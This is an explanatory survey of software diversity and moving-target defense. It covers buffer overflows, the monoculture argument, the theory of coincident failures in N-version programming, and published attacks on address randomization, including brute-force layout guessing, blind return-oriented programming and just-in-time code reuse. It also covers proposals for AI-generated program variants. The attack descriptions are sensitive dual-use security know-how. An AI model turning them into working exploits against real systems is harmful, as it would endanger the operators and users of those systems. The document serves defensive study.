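# Software diversity and moving-target defense when AI can rewrite code cheaply

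## Why identical software makes exploits valuable, and how variation might help

Software diversity means giving different computers programs that do the same job but differ internally, so that an attack built for one may fail on another. Moving-target defense applies the same idea over time by continually changing a running system, so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Diversity as a defense dates back at least to the early 1990s, but only its cheapest forms came into wide use, because writing a program several times costs several times as much. AI systems that write code have cut that cost, reopening the question of whether defenders can make each attack less valuable by making the targets differ.

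### One flaw, many machines

A small login program on a company's server might ask for a user name and copy it into 64 bytes of memory without checking its length. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Shortly after those 64 bytes, the computer stores a return address, the place in memory where it should continue once the copying ends. A 200-character name overwrites that address, and an attacker who puts the right bytes in the right place can make the computer jump to instructions the attacker chose. An input that does this is an exploit, and the technique is called a buffer overflow. The patch is a line of code that rejects names that are too long.

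To exploit the vulnerability, an attacker needs to know the exact distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the exact location of the code to run, as Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. If every customer has the same copy of the program, laid out in memory the same way, those numbers are the same everywhere. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014) describe in *SoK* how an attacker can download an identical copy, probe it in private, and then attack every system that runs it.

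An exploit is valuable because it works on many machines running identical software. Suppose one costs $200,000 to develop and works on two million machines. That is ten cents a machine, a price at which almost anybody is worth attacking. Forrest and colleagues argued that if each machine needed its own exploit, only sites with high-value information would be worth the effort, and those sites could afford stronger protection.

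Patches help less than one might hope because they also reveal the flaws they fix. An attacker can compare the old program with the new one to see which lines changed, and so where the mistake was. Franz noted in *E unibus pluram* (2010) that a significant share of exploits came from such comparisons. Everyone who installs the patch late is then exposed to an attack that the patch made easier to write.

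### The monoculture argument

A population of machines that all run the same software is called a monoculture. The best-known warning about monocultures is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, September 2003). Microsoft Windows accounted for 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and the paper compared such dominance to planting a single crop and waiting for the blight. As evidence, it cited worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It argued that the worms Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Slammer did so even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

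Geer and colleagues base their argument on the difference between redundancy and diversification. A spare server protects a company against random faults such as a dead disk, but not against an attack that works equally well on the spare. The company needs a different kind of server to protect against that attack, so they proposed that no operating system should exceed 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or a government.

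The publisher was a trade association that had already warned of Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company. The argument relies on analogy and a few famous worms, and nobody had measured how much less damage a mixed population would have suffered. The 50 percent rule also offers less protection than it seems to. If two systems each run on half the machines, one exploit still reaches half of them, and an attacker with an exploit for each system reaches them all. Nimda, which could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities, shows that attackers do combine exploits.

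Geer lost his job as a chief technology officer after the report came out. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build a form of diversity into Windows Vista, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Vista shipped with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) called ASLR a "poor man's diversity" because a single leaked address can be enough to defeat it.

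### What can vary

ASLR is a form of machine-level diversity, which automatically changes a program's memory layout or machine code without changing the logic of its source code. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can also add padding around the 64-byte buffer, reorder instructions, swap an instruction for an equivalent one, or insert instructions that do nothing. Suppose two copies of the login program both still lack the length check, but the return address lies 72 bytes from the start of the buffer in one and 104 bytes in the other. An exploit written for the first copy puts its replacement address in the wrong place in the second, which probably crashes instead of jumping where the attacker intended.

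The same program could have a second mistake, this time in its password reset. Users who forget their password can request a reset code, and the program compares what they type with the code on file. If a user has never requested one, the code on file is blank, so anyone can get into that user's account by submitting a blank code. This attack doesn't depend on any memory address, so it works however thoroughly the compiler shuffles the program.

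Lundquist, Mohan and Hamlen (2016), in *Searching for Software Diversity*, made the same point about cross-site scripting, historically one of the largest classes of vulnerability. In cross-site scripting, a website fails to clean up text from a stranger before showing it to other visitors, and their browsers run it as code. Any transformation that preserves what a program does will probably preserve this flaw too.

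Implementation diversity addresses flaws of this kind. A second programmer writes new source code for the same specification, so the logic and its mistakes may differ. The new code might store each reset request as a record with an expiry time and reject anyone without a record, so a blank code would fail. Using a language that checks lengths automatically would also prevent the overflow. But the programmer might repeat the blank-code mistake, because the specification never mentions users who haven't requested a reset. The new version can also introduce flaws that the old one didn't have.

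### Three uses of variation

A vendor can send different versions of a program to different sites so that one exploit no longer works against all of them, which is what Geer and colleagues wanted. This mostly protects the population as a whole. It does little to hinder an attacker who targets one particular bank and can get hold of the bank's version, because the attacker can study that version directly.

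A defender can also keep replacing the version on a single machine, which is called moving-target defense. If the login server restarts every night with a new memory layout, an address that the attacker learned on Monday is useless on Tuesday. This only helps against attacks that take longer than the interval between changes. A new memory layout also doesn't stop the blank reset code, which keeps working until a change alters the logic that accepts it.

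The other possibility is to run several versions side by side and compare their answers. In N-version programming, separately written versions receive the same input and the system takes the majority answer. If one of three login programs accepts a blank code and two refuse it, the attacker stays out and the disagreement alerts the defender. This works even if the attacker knows all three programs. However, the defender has to run everything three times and sort real disagreements from harmless ones, such as two programs wording an error message differently. The scheme fails if two versions accept the blank code, which is an example of a coincident failure, where two or more versions fail on the same input.

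### From program evolution to a unique copy for every user

Cohen (1993), in *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, attributed the success of attacks to "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack". Cohen proposed automatically generating equivalent programs by reordering instructions, substituting variables, adding and removing jumps, or inserting garbage code. The goal, which Cohen called the "ultimate defense", was to make an attack so complex that its cost is "too high to be worth performing", even if it would eventually succeed (quoted in Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015, *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*).

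Cohen counted two programs as equivalent if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Taken literally, that definition guarantees that the blank reset code opens every variant. It would also rule out any protection against the overflow, because that protection depends on variants reacting differently to the same malicious input.

Forrest and colleagues proposed a more useful rule, which was to randomize everything the programming language leaves open about what a program does. The language leaves open where the 200-character name lands in memory, but it fixes whether blank equals blank. They tried the idea on a real flaw in lpr, the Unix command for printing, which copied an argument from the command line into a fixed-size buffer. They changed a standard compiler so that any request for more than 16 bytes of stack memory (the area that holds such buffers and return addresses) received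 between 8 and 64 extra bytes, in steps of 8, chosen at random. The known exploit stopped working. Stack use rose by 10 to 15 percent, and the difference in running time was negligible for the two programs they timed. This was a small demonstration against an attacker who did not adapt. Because there were only eight possible amounts of padding, an attacker who could retry against a single padded buffer would not need many attempts.

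Franz proposed doing this for everyone through app stores. A "multicompiler" in the store would produce a unique binary (the machine-code file that a computer runs) for each download, with no extra effort from programmers or users. Franz argued that four developments had made this practical: people now downloaded software instead of buying it on discs, compilers had become reliable enough that vendors did not need to test every binary, cloud computing could be rented by the hour, and most programs ran fast enough that users would tolerate a small slowdown. The scheme also addressed the problem with patches, because each update would fit only one unique copy and an attacker would need a matching pair of old and new versions to make a useful comparison.

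Homescu and colleagues built such a system for the Firefox browser. Compiling a million copies, each with different machine code, would have cost between about $7,000 and $13,500 at April 2013 cloud prices, or roughly a cent each.

Implementation diversity, which means writing several versions of the same program, was still uncommon. Forrest and colleagues had already ranked it as the most expensive option, with changes at compile time and load time being cheaper. In 2016, Lundquist and colleagues still found it mainly in fields such as aerospace, where a failure costs more than a second development team. Besides the cost of writing the versions, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Campos, 2026) lists the costs of validation, maintenance and deployment. A company with three login programs, for example, has to test all three and add any new feature,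 such as fingerprint login, to each one.

### Proposals to let AI write the versions

Lundquist and colleagues proposed diversifying software through program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that satisfies a given specification. Synthesis tools normally return one program and discard slower candidates that are just as correct. The group suggested keeping those candidates as a source of deeper variety than any compiler could supply. Their experiments with a synthesis tool called Rosette were small, and the group claimed only preliminary support for the idea. They also acknowledged that a correct program can still be insecure. A specification for a sorting program, for example, requires the output to be in order but doesn't usually list the library functions with known vulnerabilities that the program must avoid. They also warned that malware authors could use the same search to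 disguise their code.

Language models make a looser version of this possible, since they can start from an English description or existing code. *Galapagos* (2024) proposes that one model write all the versions for N-version programming "at virtually no cost". The tool checks its variants against the original program, which suits its demonstrated purpose of guarding against compiler bugs. But a strict check of that kind would also preserve the blank-code mistake in every variant.

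A more permissive scheme would use tests as the filter. For each function in a program, a model writes a specification, then writes several new implementations from it, and the developer keeps those that pass all the tests. With 10,000 functions and two versions of each, recording which versions a user has takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, so the records for a million users would take only about 1.25 gigabytes. The protection is weaker than the astronomical number of possible combinations suggests. If one of the two versions of a single function contains a serious flaw, half of all users have it. An exploit that needs particular versions of five functions at once would work on about one user in 32. The tests also have to be very good, or the rewriting will introduce many ordinary bugs. And if a model makes the same mistake in both versions, the variation doesn't protect users from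 it.

Interest in software diversity grew in the spring of 2026, as AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 monoculture report, expected some diversity to arise on its own. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier imagined people asking an AI for a spreadsheet program, using it and then deleting it. An outside attacker would generally have no copy of the program to study, and its flaws would disappear when it was deleted. Schneier called this variety an advantage to the defender, but conceded that such AI-made software was generally full of vulnerabilities at the time. The advantage also shrinks if people upload their programs to shared libraries, where attackers can download them too.

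The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, proposed producing this variety deliberately through "stochastic code generation". Developers would prove the critical core of a system correct, and coding agents would then vary whatever the specification leaves open, such as the order of packets or the way a parser handles odd cases. This would produce millions of slightly different implementations, and a service could change a little each time its operators redeploy it. The proposal applies the principle of Forrest and colleagues to program logic instead of memory layout. Unlike padding a buffer, varying program logic can create a security hole when two programs read the same odd message differently, for instance when a filter judges a request harmless and the server behind it reads the request another way. Madhavapeddy offered the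 proposal as speculation and had not built it.

Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim in *Rising From the Ashes*, a position paper without experiments. They list four reasons why moving-target defense and software diversification never spread widely: changes often have to come within seconds, too fast for human staff; few people have the necessary expertise in compilers or networks; a design for one system rarely carries over to another; and nobody has a tractable method for deciding what to vary, how often and with what trade-offs. They argue that AI agents could analyze a system, generate the variants and schedule the changes. That seems plausible for the first three obstacles, which are largely problems of labor. The fourth is different because an agent that can produce a new variant every minute still needs a way to tell whether it is harder to attack than the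 last.

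## Theory: when diversity lowers an attacker's profit

A new variant is harder to attack if existing exploits fail on it and attackers cannot cheaply adapt them. This depends on flaw overlap, the share of variants that contain a given vulnerability, and adaptation cost, the amount an attacker must spend to make an exploit for one variant work on another. Padding a buffer is meant to raise the adaptation cost but leaves the overlap at 100 percent, whereas rewriting a program can also lower the overlap.

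### What an exploit earns

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 machines are worth $10 each to an attacker and that the first working exploit costs $20,000. If every machine runs the same program, the attacker takes in $100,000 and makes a profit of $80,000.

Now divide the machines equally among 100 variants, so that each variant runs on 100 machines worth $1,000 in total. An attacker who tries every variant pays the adaptation cost 99 times but collects only where the flaw is present:

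profit = (flaw overlap × $100,000) − $20,000 − (99 × adaptation cost)

| Population | Flaw overlap | Adaptation cost | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program everywhere | 100% | none | $80,000 profit |
| 100 variants | 100% | $25 | $77,525 profit |
| 100 variants | 100% | $5,000 | $19,000 loss, stopping after the first variant |
| 100 variants | 30% | $25 | $7,525 profit |

If adapting the attack costs $25 per variant, covering a hundred different versions of the same flaw costs only about $2,500, so varying the flaw's form does little to reduce the attacker's profit. At $5,000, each further variant costs five times what it brings in, so the attacker stops after the first and never recovers the $20,000. Removing the flaw from 70 of the variants cuts the profit by about 90 percent even when adaptation is cheap, because 7,000 of the machines no longer have a flaw to exploit.

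The model assumes a fixed adaptation cost, which favors the defender. Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, expect the cost to fall as the attacker notices what the variants have in common, until diversity gives no additional benefit. Suppose the first adaptation costs $5,000 and each later one costs half as much as the one before. All 99 would cost about $10,000. An attacker willing to lose money on the first three adaptations would make a profit of $70,000, where the table shows a loss. Testing how hard it is to adapt an exploit to one new variant can therefore mislead. Coffman and Gearhart recommend measuring how far a single exploit can be reused across a whole population.

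The number of variants matters too. If every machine has a unique copy, as in Franz's app store, an adaptation cost of $25 per copy is enough to protect a machine worth $10 to an attacker, but not one worth $10,000. If an AI agent could adapt the exploit for ten cents a copy, adapting it to all 10,000 copies would cost about $1,000.

Low overlap protects the population only while new exploits are expensive, since the 70 variants without this flaw may have others. In the extreme case, each of the 100 variants has one flaw that no other variant shares. At $20,000 per exploit, nobody would attack a variant worth $1,000. If finding and exploiting a new flaw cost only $500, an attacker could attack every variant separately and make a profit of $50,000.

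Failed attempts also put the attacker at risk of detection, because they crash programs and leave traces in logs. In the 30 percent case, 70 attempts fail. If each failure has a 2 percent chance of alerting the vendor, who then patches the flaw, the attacker has only a 24 percent chance of getting through all 70 unnoticed. In *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture*, Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues describe a system they built, Helix, that keeps changing a program's form, which makes attacks easier to notice, and uses evidence from the failed attacks to generate patches automatically. As a side effect, an attacker with a minor target can trigger a patch that ruins the same exploit for someone with a more valuable target.

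### How many breaches an attacker needs

The analysis so far assumes that each machine is worth something separate to the attacker, which is often wrong inside a single organization. Suppose a company has 20 servers and any given program has a 5 percent chance of having a hole the attacker can use. If all the servers run the same program, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are open. If they run 20 variants whose holes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

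The average number of open servers is one in both cases, but diversity replaces a small chance of losing every server with a large chance of losing at least one. That is a good trade for a company that fears a total outage. If every server holds the same customer database, though, an attacker needs to breach only one to steal it, and diversity makes the theft about 13 times as likely.

The same two programs can help the defender if an attacker has to get through both. If each layer has a 5 percent chance of having a hole, and we again assume independence, the chance of getting through two different layers is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

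Some systems are in both situations at once. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that receives its sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote. An attacker has to break two channels to sabotage the motor but only one to spy on it. If each channel has an independent 5 percent chance of being breakable, the chance of sabotage is 0.7 percent and the chance of spying is 14 percent. With a single channel, both would be 5 percent.

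How much diversity helps also depends on the type of attack. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates domain names into addresses. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker has to do about 13 times the work to get into all of them. If the same defect opens a back door in all 13, getting into all of them takes little more work than getting into one. An attacker might also find a way to corrupt one server so that it subverts the rest.

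Layered defenses multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker has to defeat them together. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, considered combining address randomization with a scheme that scrambles a program's machine code using a secret key. Suppose there are about 17 million possible memory layouts and the attacker is guessing one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. The attacker faces 4.3 billion combinations if they learn nothing until both guesses are right, but only about 17 million plus 256 possibilities if they can test the layout first and then the key.

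### Why separately written versions fail together

The 0.25 percent figure assumes that the holes in the two layers are independent. Engineers long hoped to justify this assumption by keeping programming teams apart, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separating the teams does not guarantee independence.

They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. The difficulty of an input x is θ(x), the share of those programs that fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p, the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

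Now choose two programs independently. On one particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over random inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability of a coincident failure would be p² alone. Variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so coincident failures will almost always be more common than they would be under independence.

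Suppose that 10 percent of inputs each defeat 10 percent of versions and that the other inputs defeat none. A single version then fails on 1 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01 percent of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent of 10 percent), which is ten times as high. Once one version has failed, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other version has a 10 percent chance of failing instead of 1 percent. This happens even if no programmer copies another's work. The blank reset code is a difficult input in this sense.

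The penalty can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. A single version fails 0.58 percent of the time. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034 percent of the time, but the true figure is 0.37 percent. Adding the second version therefore removes about a third of the failures instead of nearly all of them.

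Taking a majority vote among more versions helps less than expected for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17. Adding versions can even make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would write a program that accepts a blank reset code, a single program accepts it with probability 60 percent, a majority of three with probability 65 percent and a majority of five with probability 68 percent.

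Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions written by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and its own average failure rate, p_A and p_B. For one version from each:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example, suppose that method B has trouble with a completely different 10 percent of inputs. Each version still fails on 1 percent of inputs, but they never fail together. If the methods share half of their difficult inputs, both versions fail on 0.05 percent of inputs,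 which is five times the independent rate but half the rate for two versions from the same method.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Evans and colleagues show how designers can build one in for at least one class of attack. They run two copies of a program side by side on the same input, one using only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. An exploit that has to supply an absolute address can work on at most one copy, and the difference in the copies' behavior raises an alarm. This defense works even if the attacker knows everything about both copies, but it does not protect against the blank reset code.

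For AI-written software, it is natural to treat repeated answers from one model to one prompt as coming from a single method, while changing the model, the language or the prompt may give a different one. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* applied both theories to AI-written programs and found that correlated failures remain. Changing methods also does not always help, because a different method can be worse. Suppose method A is the one in the example above, and 20 percent of method B's programs fail on any given input. A program from A and a program from B would then both fail on 0.2 percent of inputs, twice as often as two programs from A, even though the covariance is zero.

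### Replacing a version before the attack is finished

Moving-target defense also limits the time an attacker has to break in. The simplest model compares the replacement period with the duration of an attack, from the first look at the current version to the completed break-in. Suppose a server switches to a new version every 24 hours, and an attacker starts at a random moment and has to begin again after each change. A six-hour attack then finishes in time with probability 1 − 6/24, or 75 percent. A ten-minute attack succeeds about 99 percent of the time, and one that takes more than 24 hours never does. An attacker who knows the schedule can start just after a change and complete any attack shorter than 24 hours. If AI makes attacks ten times as fast, the defender has to replace versions ten times as often to keep the attacker's chance of success the same.

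The race matters only if the change makes the attacker's knowledge useless. Evans and colleagues list attacks that work despite the change. Some exploits, like the blank reset code, never depended on what changes. Others trick the program into applying its own secret transformation to the attacker's data, so changing the secret doesn't stop them. Replacement also does little against plain guessing. With 65,536 possible memory layouts, an attacker who rules out each wrong guess needs about 33,000 attempts on average. If the layout changes after every attempt, the attacker can't rule any out, but the average only doubles, to 65,536.

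Changing the secret repeatedly helps much more against attacks that discover it piece by piece. Evans and colleagues analyzed a four-byte key for scrambled machine code that the attacker can discover one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so 1,024 probes are always enough, whereas guessing the whole key at once could take 4.3 billion. Le Goues and colleagues put the time for one probe at about 20 milliseconds, so the attacker can find a fixed key in about 20 seconds. If the defender changes the key after every 100 probes, the attacker needs roughly 25 minutes for an even chance of success. If the defender changes it after every four probes, the attacker has to get all four bytes right at the first try and needs about seven and a half years for an even chance.

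Helix changed its key every 100 milliseconds, or about once every five probes. By the same arithmetic, a single attacker would need almost two years for an even chance of success. But Le Goues and colleagues warned that an attacker with a network of hijacked computers could probe in parallel, and 20 computers would be enough to cut that to around six minutes.

Once the attacker is inside, replacing the program may come too late. Every correct version of the login program has to accept a valid password, even a stolen one. An administrator account that the attacker created is stored in the user database, which normally survives a change of program. Replacing the program also doesn't undo the theft of files the attacker has already copied. To remove such an intruder, the defender also has to change the passwords and keys, check the stored data and clean every part of the machine where the attacker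 could have left something.

Mitchell (2016), in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, modeled a patient attacker who can pause and resume while a system rotates through several configurations. The attacker succeeds if at least one configuration is exploitable and every implant, meaning malware left on the system, escapes detection. Suppose there are 20 configurations, each with a 5 percent chance of being exploitable, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of detecting each implant. If one implant survives all the configuration changes, the attacker succeeds 58 percent of the time. If the changes keep wiping the implant, so that the attacker needs ten, the attacker succeeds 22 percent of the time.

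A system that never changed would have only one configuration, and the attacker would succeed 4.5 percent of the time. Rotation gives a patient attacker 20 chances to find a hole, and in this example the defender benefits only by forcing the attacker to plant at least 26 implants. Whether rotation helps the defender depends on whether each change removes what the attacker left behind.

### Attackers choose their inputs

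The models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller come from reliability engineering, where inputs arrive by chance. An attacker instead searches for inputs that cause failures and sends only those. If two versions share a flaw that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion requests, the pair counts as highly reliable, but anyone who finds the flaw can attack both versions.

Suppose a system has two layers of defense, both filters that look for hostile traffic. Each filter misses half of one type of attack, which makes up 10 percent of the total, and catches everything else. Each misses 5 percent of attacks on average, so if those misses were independent, 0.25 percent of attacks would get past both. If both filters are weak against the same type, 2.5 percent get past both, even if their misses within that type are independent. An attacker who works this out and sends only that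 type gets through 25 percent of the time. If the filters are weak against different types, nothing gets through. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defenses separately for each category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks that determines the average.

For security, then, whether two versions share any exploitable mistake matters more than how often they fail together in normal use. Suppose there are 50 possible mistakes and each occurs independently in 10 percent of versions. The chance that two versions share a particular mistake is only 1 percent, but the chance that they share at least one of the 50 is about 40 percent. How often normal use triggers a mistake doesn't affect this chance. The risk falls when versions contain fewer mistakes or different ones.

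The reliability models also describe averages over all the pairs of versions that a method might produce, but a bank has one particular pair, which may be much better or worse than average. The models ignore what happens after the code is written, too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. This matters for schemes that keep every AI-written variant that passes a common set of tests, because the variants that pass may all share mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

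Littlewood and colleagues considered the difficulty function practically impossible to estimate, because it would take many independently written programs for the same task. AI has removed much of that obstacle, since a researcher can now generate thousands of versions and count how many fail on each input. But the count covers only the inputs the researcher tries, and an attacker can try others.

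## Experiments with randomized layouts and moving targets

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) is the only kind of software diversity that almost every computer now uses, and researchers have been attacking it since the early 2000s. Most of their experiments leave the software flaw in place and measure how much work an attacker must do to make an exploit succeed against a layout they have not seen.

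### How ASLR makes an exploit miss

Most operating systems let a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. An attacker who overflows the login program's 64-byte buffer therefore can't put new code in the long user name and jump to it. Instead, the attacker jumps to code already in memory, such as the library function that runs system commands, so the exploit has to contain that function's address.

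Suppose the library starts at address 1,024,000 in the attacker's own copy of the program and the function is 50,000 bytes after that. The exploit overwrites the return address with 1,074,000. On the company's server, ASLR adds a random offset to the library's starting address each time the program starts. If the offset is 81,920, the function is at 1,155,920, and address 1,074,000 holds something else or nothing. The program jumps there and almost certainly crashes, which stops a login process but doesn't give the attacker control of the server.

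Basic ASLR moves memory in a few large blocks. PaX, which brought it to Linux in 2000, used one random offset for the program's own code and data, another for libraries and the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs), and a third for the stack. Relative positions within each block stay the same, so anyone who learns one library address can calculate the others.

Some memory attacks don't require the attacker to know an address. Evans and colleagues point out that if a buffer and a more important value are in the same record, the attacker only needs to know the distance between them. For example, if the login program stores the user name just before a flag that marks administrators, a name that is slightly too long sets the flag wherever the record is in memory. Like other machine-level diversity, ASLR also doesn't fix logic flaws such as the blank reset code. It doesn't stop a page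 that lacks a permission check from showing one customer another's invoices, or prevent an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

Randomization can protect against a few logic flaws if it is applied to a higher-level language. Noncespaces, described by Le Goues and colleagues, randomizes the tags that a website writes into its own pages. An attacker can't guess the current tags, so the visitor's browser can recognize an injected script and refuse to run it. This blocks cross-site scripting, which no change of memory layout would do. But the browser has to support it, and somebody had to design it for that one class of flaw.

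### Guessing the layout

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested whether an attacker could guess the randomized addresses. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX. That version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they planted one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on.

The library could sit in only 65,536 places because PaX randomized just 16 bits of its 32-bit address. The lowest 12 bits give a position within a page, the 4,096-byte unit in which the system allocates memory. PaX left the top four fixed so that programs could still get large unbroken stretches of memory.

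Apache serves visitors through child processes copied from a parent process. A wrong guess crashed a child, and the parent replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang, which revealed where the library was. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216, which works out to about 150 guesses a second. That speed depended on Apache's default limit of 150 children at a time, so the attack would have taken longer on a server that handled fewer visitors at once.

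Picking a new layout after every guess only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, as the theory predicts, because it only stops the attacker from ruling out wrong layouts. Shacham and colleagues, who proved the result, put the gain at one bit, since adding one random bit to a fixed layout would also double the average. Changing the layout more than once per guess adds no further protection. An attacker is certain to find a fixed layout within 65,536 guesses, but has only a 63 percent chance of finding one that changes after every guess.

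Extra random bits help much more. Without a redesign, a 32-bit system could offer about 20 bits at most, which would delay an attacker working at the speed of the Apache attack by roughly an hour on average. With 40 bits, the average delay would be about 115 years. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits and considered moving to them the most promising solution.

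"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" argues that crash detectors offer limited protection. An administrator would have less than four minutes to react to the average attack, and a detector that shuts the server down lets anyone who can crash it take the site offline. If the detector reacts only when there are ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and find the library in about two and a half days on average. However, that gives an administrator time to notice the crashes in the log, and a slow attack is much less useful to a worm.

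### Reading the layout from a running program

64-bit machines had fewer random bits than Shacham and colleagues had hoped. In 2014, *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, reported 28 on Linux and 16 on Mac OS X. Guessing all 28 bits at once would take 134 million attempts on average. Their attack needed about 640 because it discovered the layout one byte at a time.

The method relies on an overflow that can overwrite part of an address stored in the server's memory. The server crashes unless the new byte matches the old one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing it takes 128 attempts on average. As in the Apache attack, the parent process gives every new child the same layout, so the attacker can keep each correct byte and move on to the next. The same method reveals a stack canary, a secret value stored next to the return address that lets the program detect an overflow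 and halt.

The attack, called blind return-oriented programming, doesn't require a copy of the program. An automated tool observes which inputs crash the server and uses this to find enough usable pieces of existing code to make the server send its own program file over the network. The attacker can then use conventional exploitation methods. In the group's tests, the tool succeeded against the nginx web server in 2,401 requests and one minute, against the MySQL database with a flawed encryption library in 3,851 requests and 20 minutes, and against a colleague's small server, about which the group knew nothing in advance, in 1,950 requests and five minutes.

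The blind attack undermines schemes that protect software by making each copy unique or keeping it secret. Bittau and colleagues compared the same version of nginx as compiled for three releases of Debian Linux. The program's code started at a different address in each, and the number of code fragments of one kind that an attacker could use ranged from 206 to 323. A one-byte difference is enough to break an exploit that relies on addresses worked out in advance, so ordinary variation in how people build software already gave some of the protection that a unique copy promises. The blind attack works despite that variation, but the attacker must still find an input that triggers the overflow, and the crashes are conspicuous.

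Changing the layout after each crash at most doubles the work of plain guessing, but it stops this attack almost completely because a byte learned from one child process is useless against the next. MySQL did restart from scratch after every crash, and the attack still worked, but only because the default settings left MySQL's own code at a fixed address and the flaw let the attacker skip the canary. Spreading requests across several differently randomized machines can also defeat the attack. Delaying each restart is a weaker defense. With a 30-second delay, a version of the attack tuned to nginx would need about eight hours, so it could finish overnight at a small site.

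Other researchers had tried to strengthen ASLR by shuffling the code itself, so that one leaked address would no longer reveal the rest. This approach, called fine-grained ASLR, can reorder functions, move individual instructions and swap one instruction for an equivalent. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*, published by Snow, Monrose and colleagues in 2013, presented an attack on it. The attack assumes that the target has one flaw that lets the attacker read memory and another that lets the attacker take control. It also assumes that the attacker can run a script inside the target, as any web page can in a browser. Starting from one known code address, the script reads a page of code, follows the references in it to other pages, picks out usable pieces and assembles the exploit on the spot, so the attacker does not need to know the layout in advance.

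The whole process took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8 with a real vulnerability. For Internet Explorer 10, the group planted flaws in their own plug-in, and the process took 15.4 seconds with one flaw and 2.3 seconds with another.

Snow and colleagues also examined 52 Windows libraries that a published tool had randomized. The tool's developers had reported that it eliminated about 10 percent of the pieces of code useful to an attacker and probably broke another 80 percent. Snow and colleagues found slightly more usable pieces in the randomized libraries than in the originals. The two results are compatible because the developers had tested an attacker who looked for pieces in a different copy of the program, whereas Snow and colleagues searched the copy under attack. A diversity tool can therefore perform very well against an old exploit while adding almost no difficulty for an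 exploit that adapts itself. In later tests, though, fine-grained randomization at the level of single instructions defeated the search techniques then in use.

### Comparing variants as they run

All these attacks work by discovering a secret about the layout. In the side-by-side arrangement that Evans and colleagues describe, one copy uses only addresses beginning with 0 and the other only addresses beginning with 1, so there is no secret to discover. This arrangement is called an N-variant system, and a 2006 prototype applied it to Apache. Running variants together and comparing their behavior is generally called multi-variant execution.

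The variants in an N-variant system must stay in equivalent states on ordinary input, so that they give the same answers. If an attack of the chosen type takes over one variant, the same input must put another into a state that a monitor can recognize, such as a crash. N-version programming relies on the hope that separate programmers make different mistakes, whereas the designers of an N-variant system build in a specific difference and can then argue that no attack of that type will work on both variants.

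The prototype's monitor runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When one variant makes a request to the kernel, such as to read a file or send data, the kernel pauses it until the other variant makes its own request, then compares the two. If they match, the kernel carries out the action once and gives both variants the result. If they differ or a variant crashes, the server stops before any harmful request goes through. An earlier version ran the variants on separate machines and compared only their replies to visitors. Harmless differences such as timestamps could cause false alarms, and an attacker who altered files on one machine without changing its replies might go undetected.

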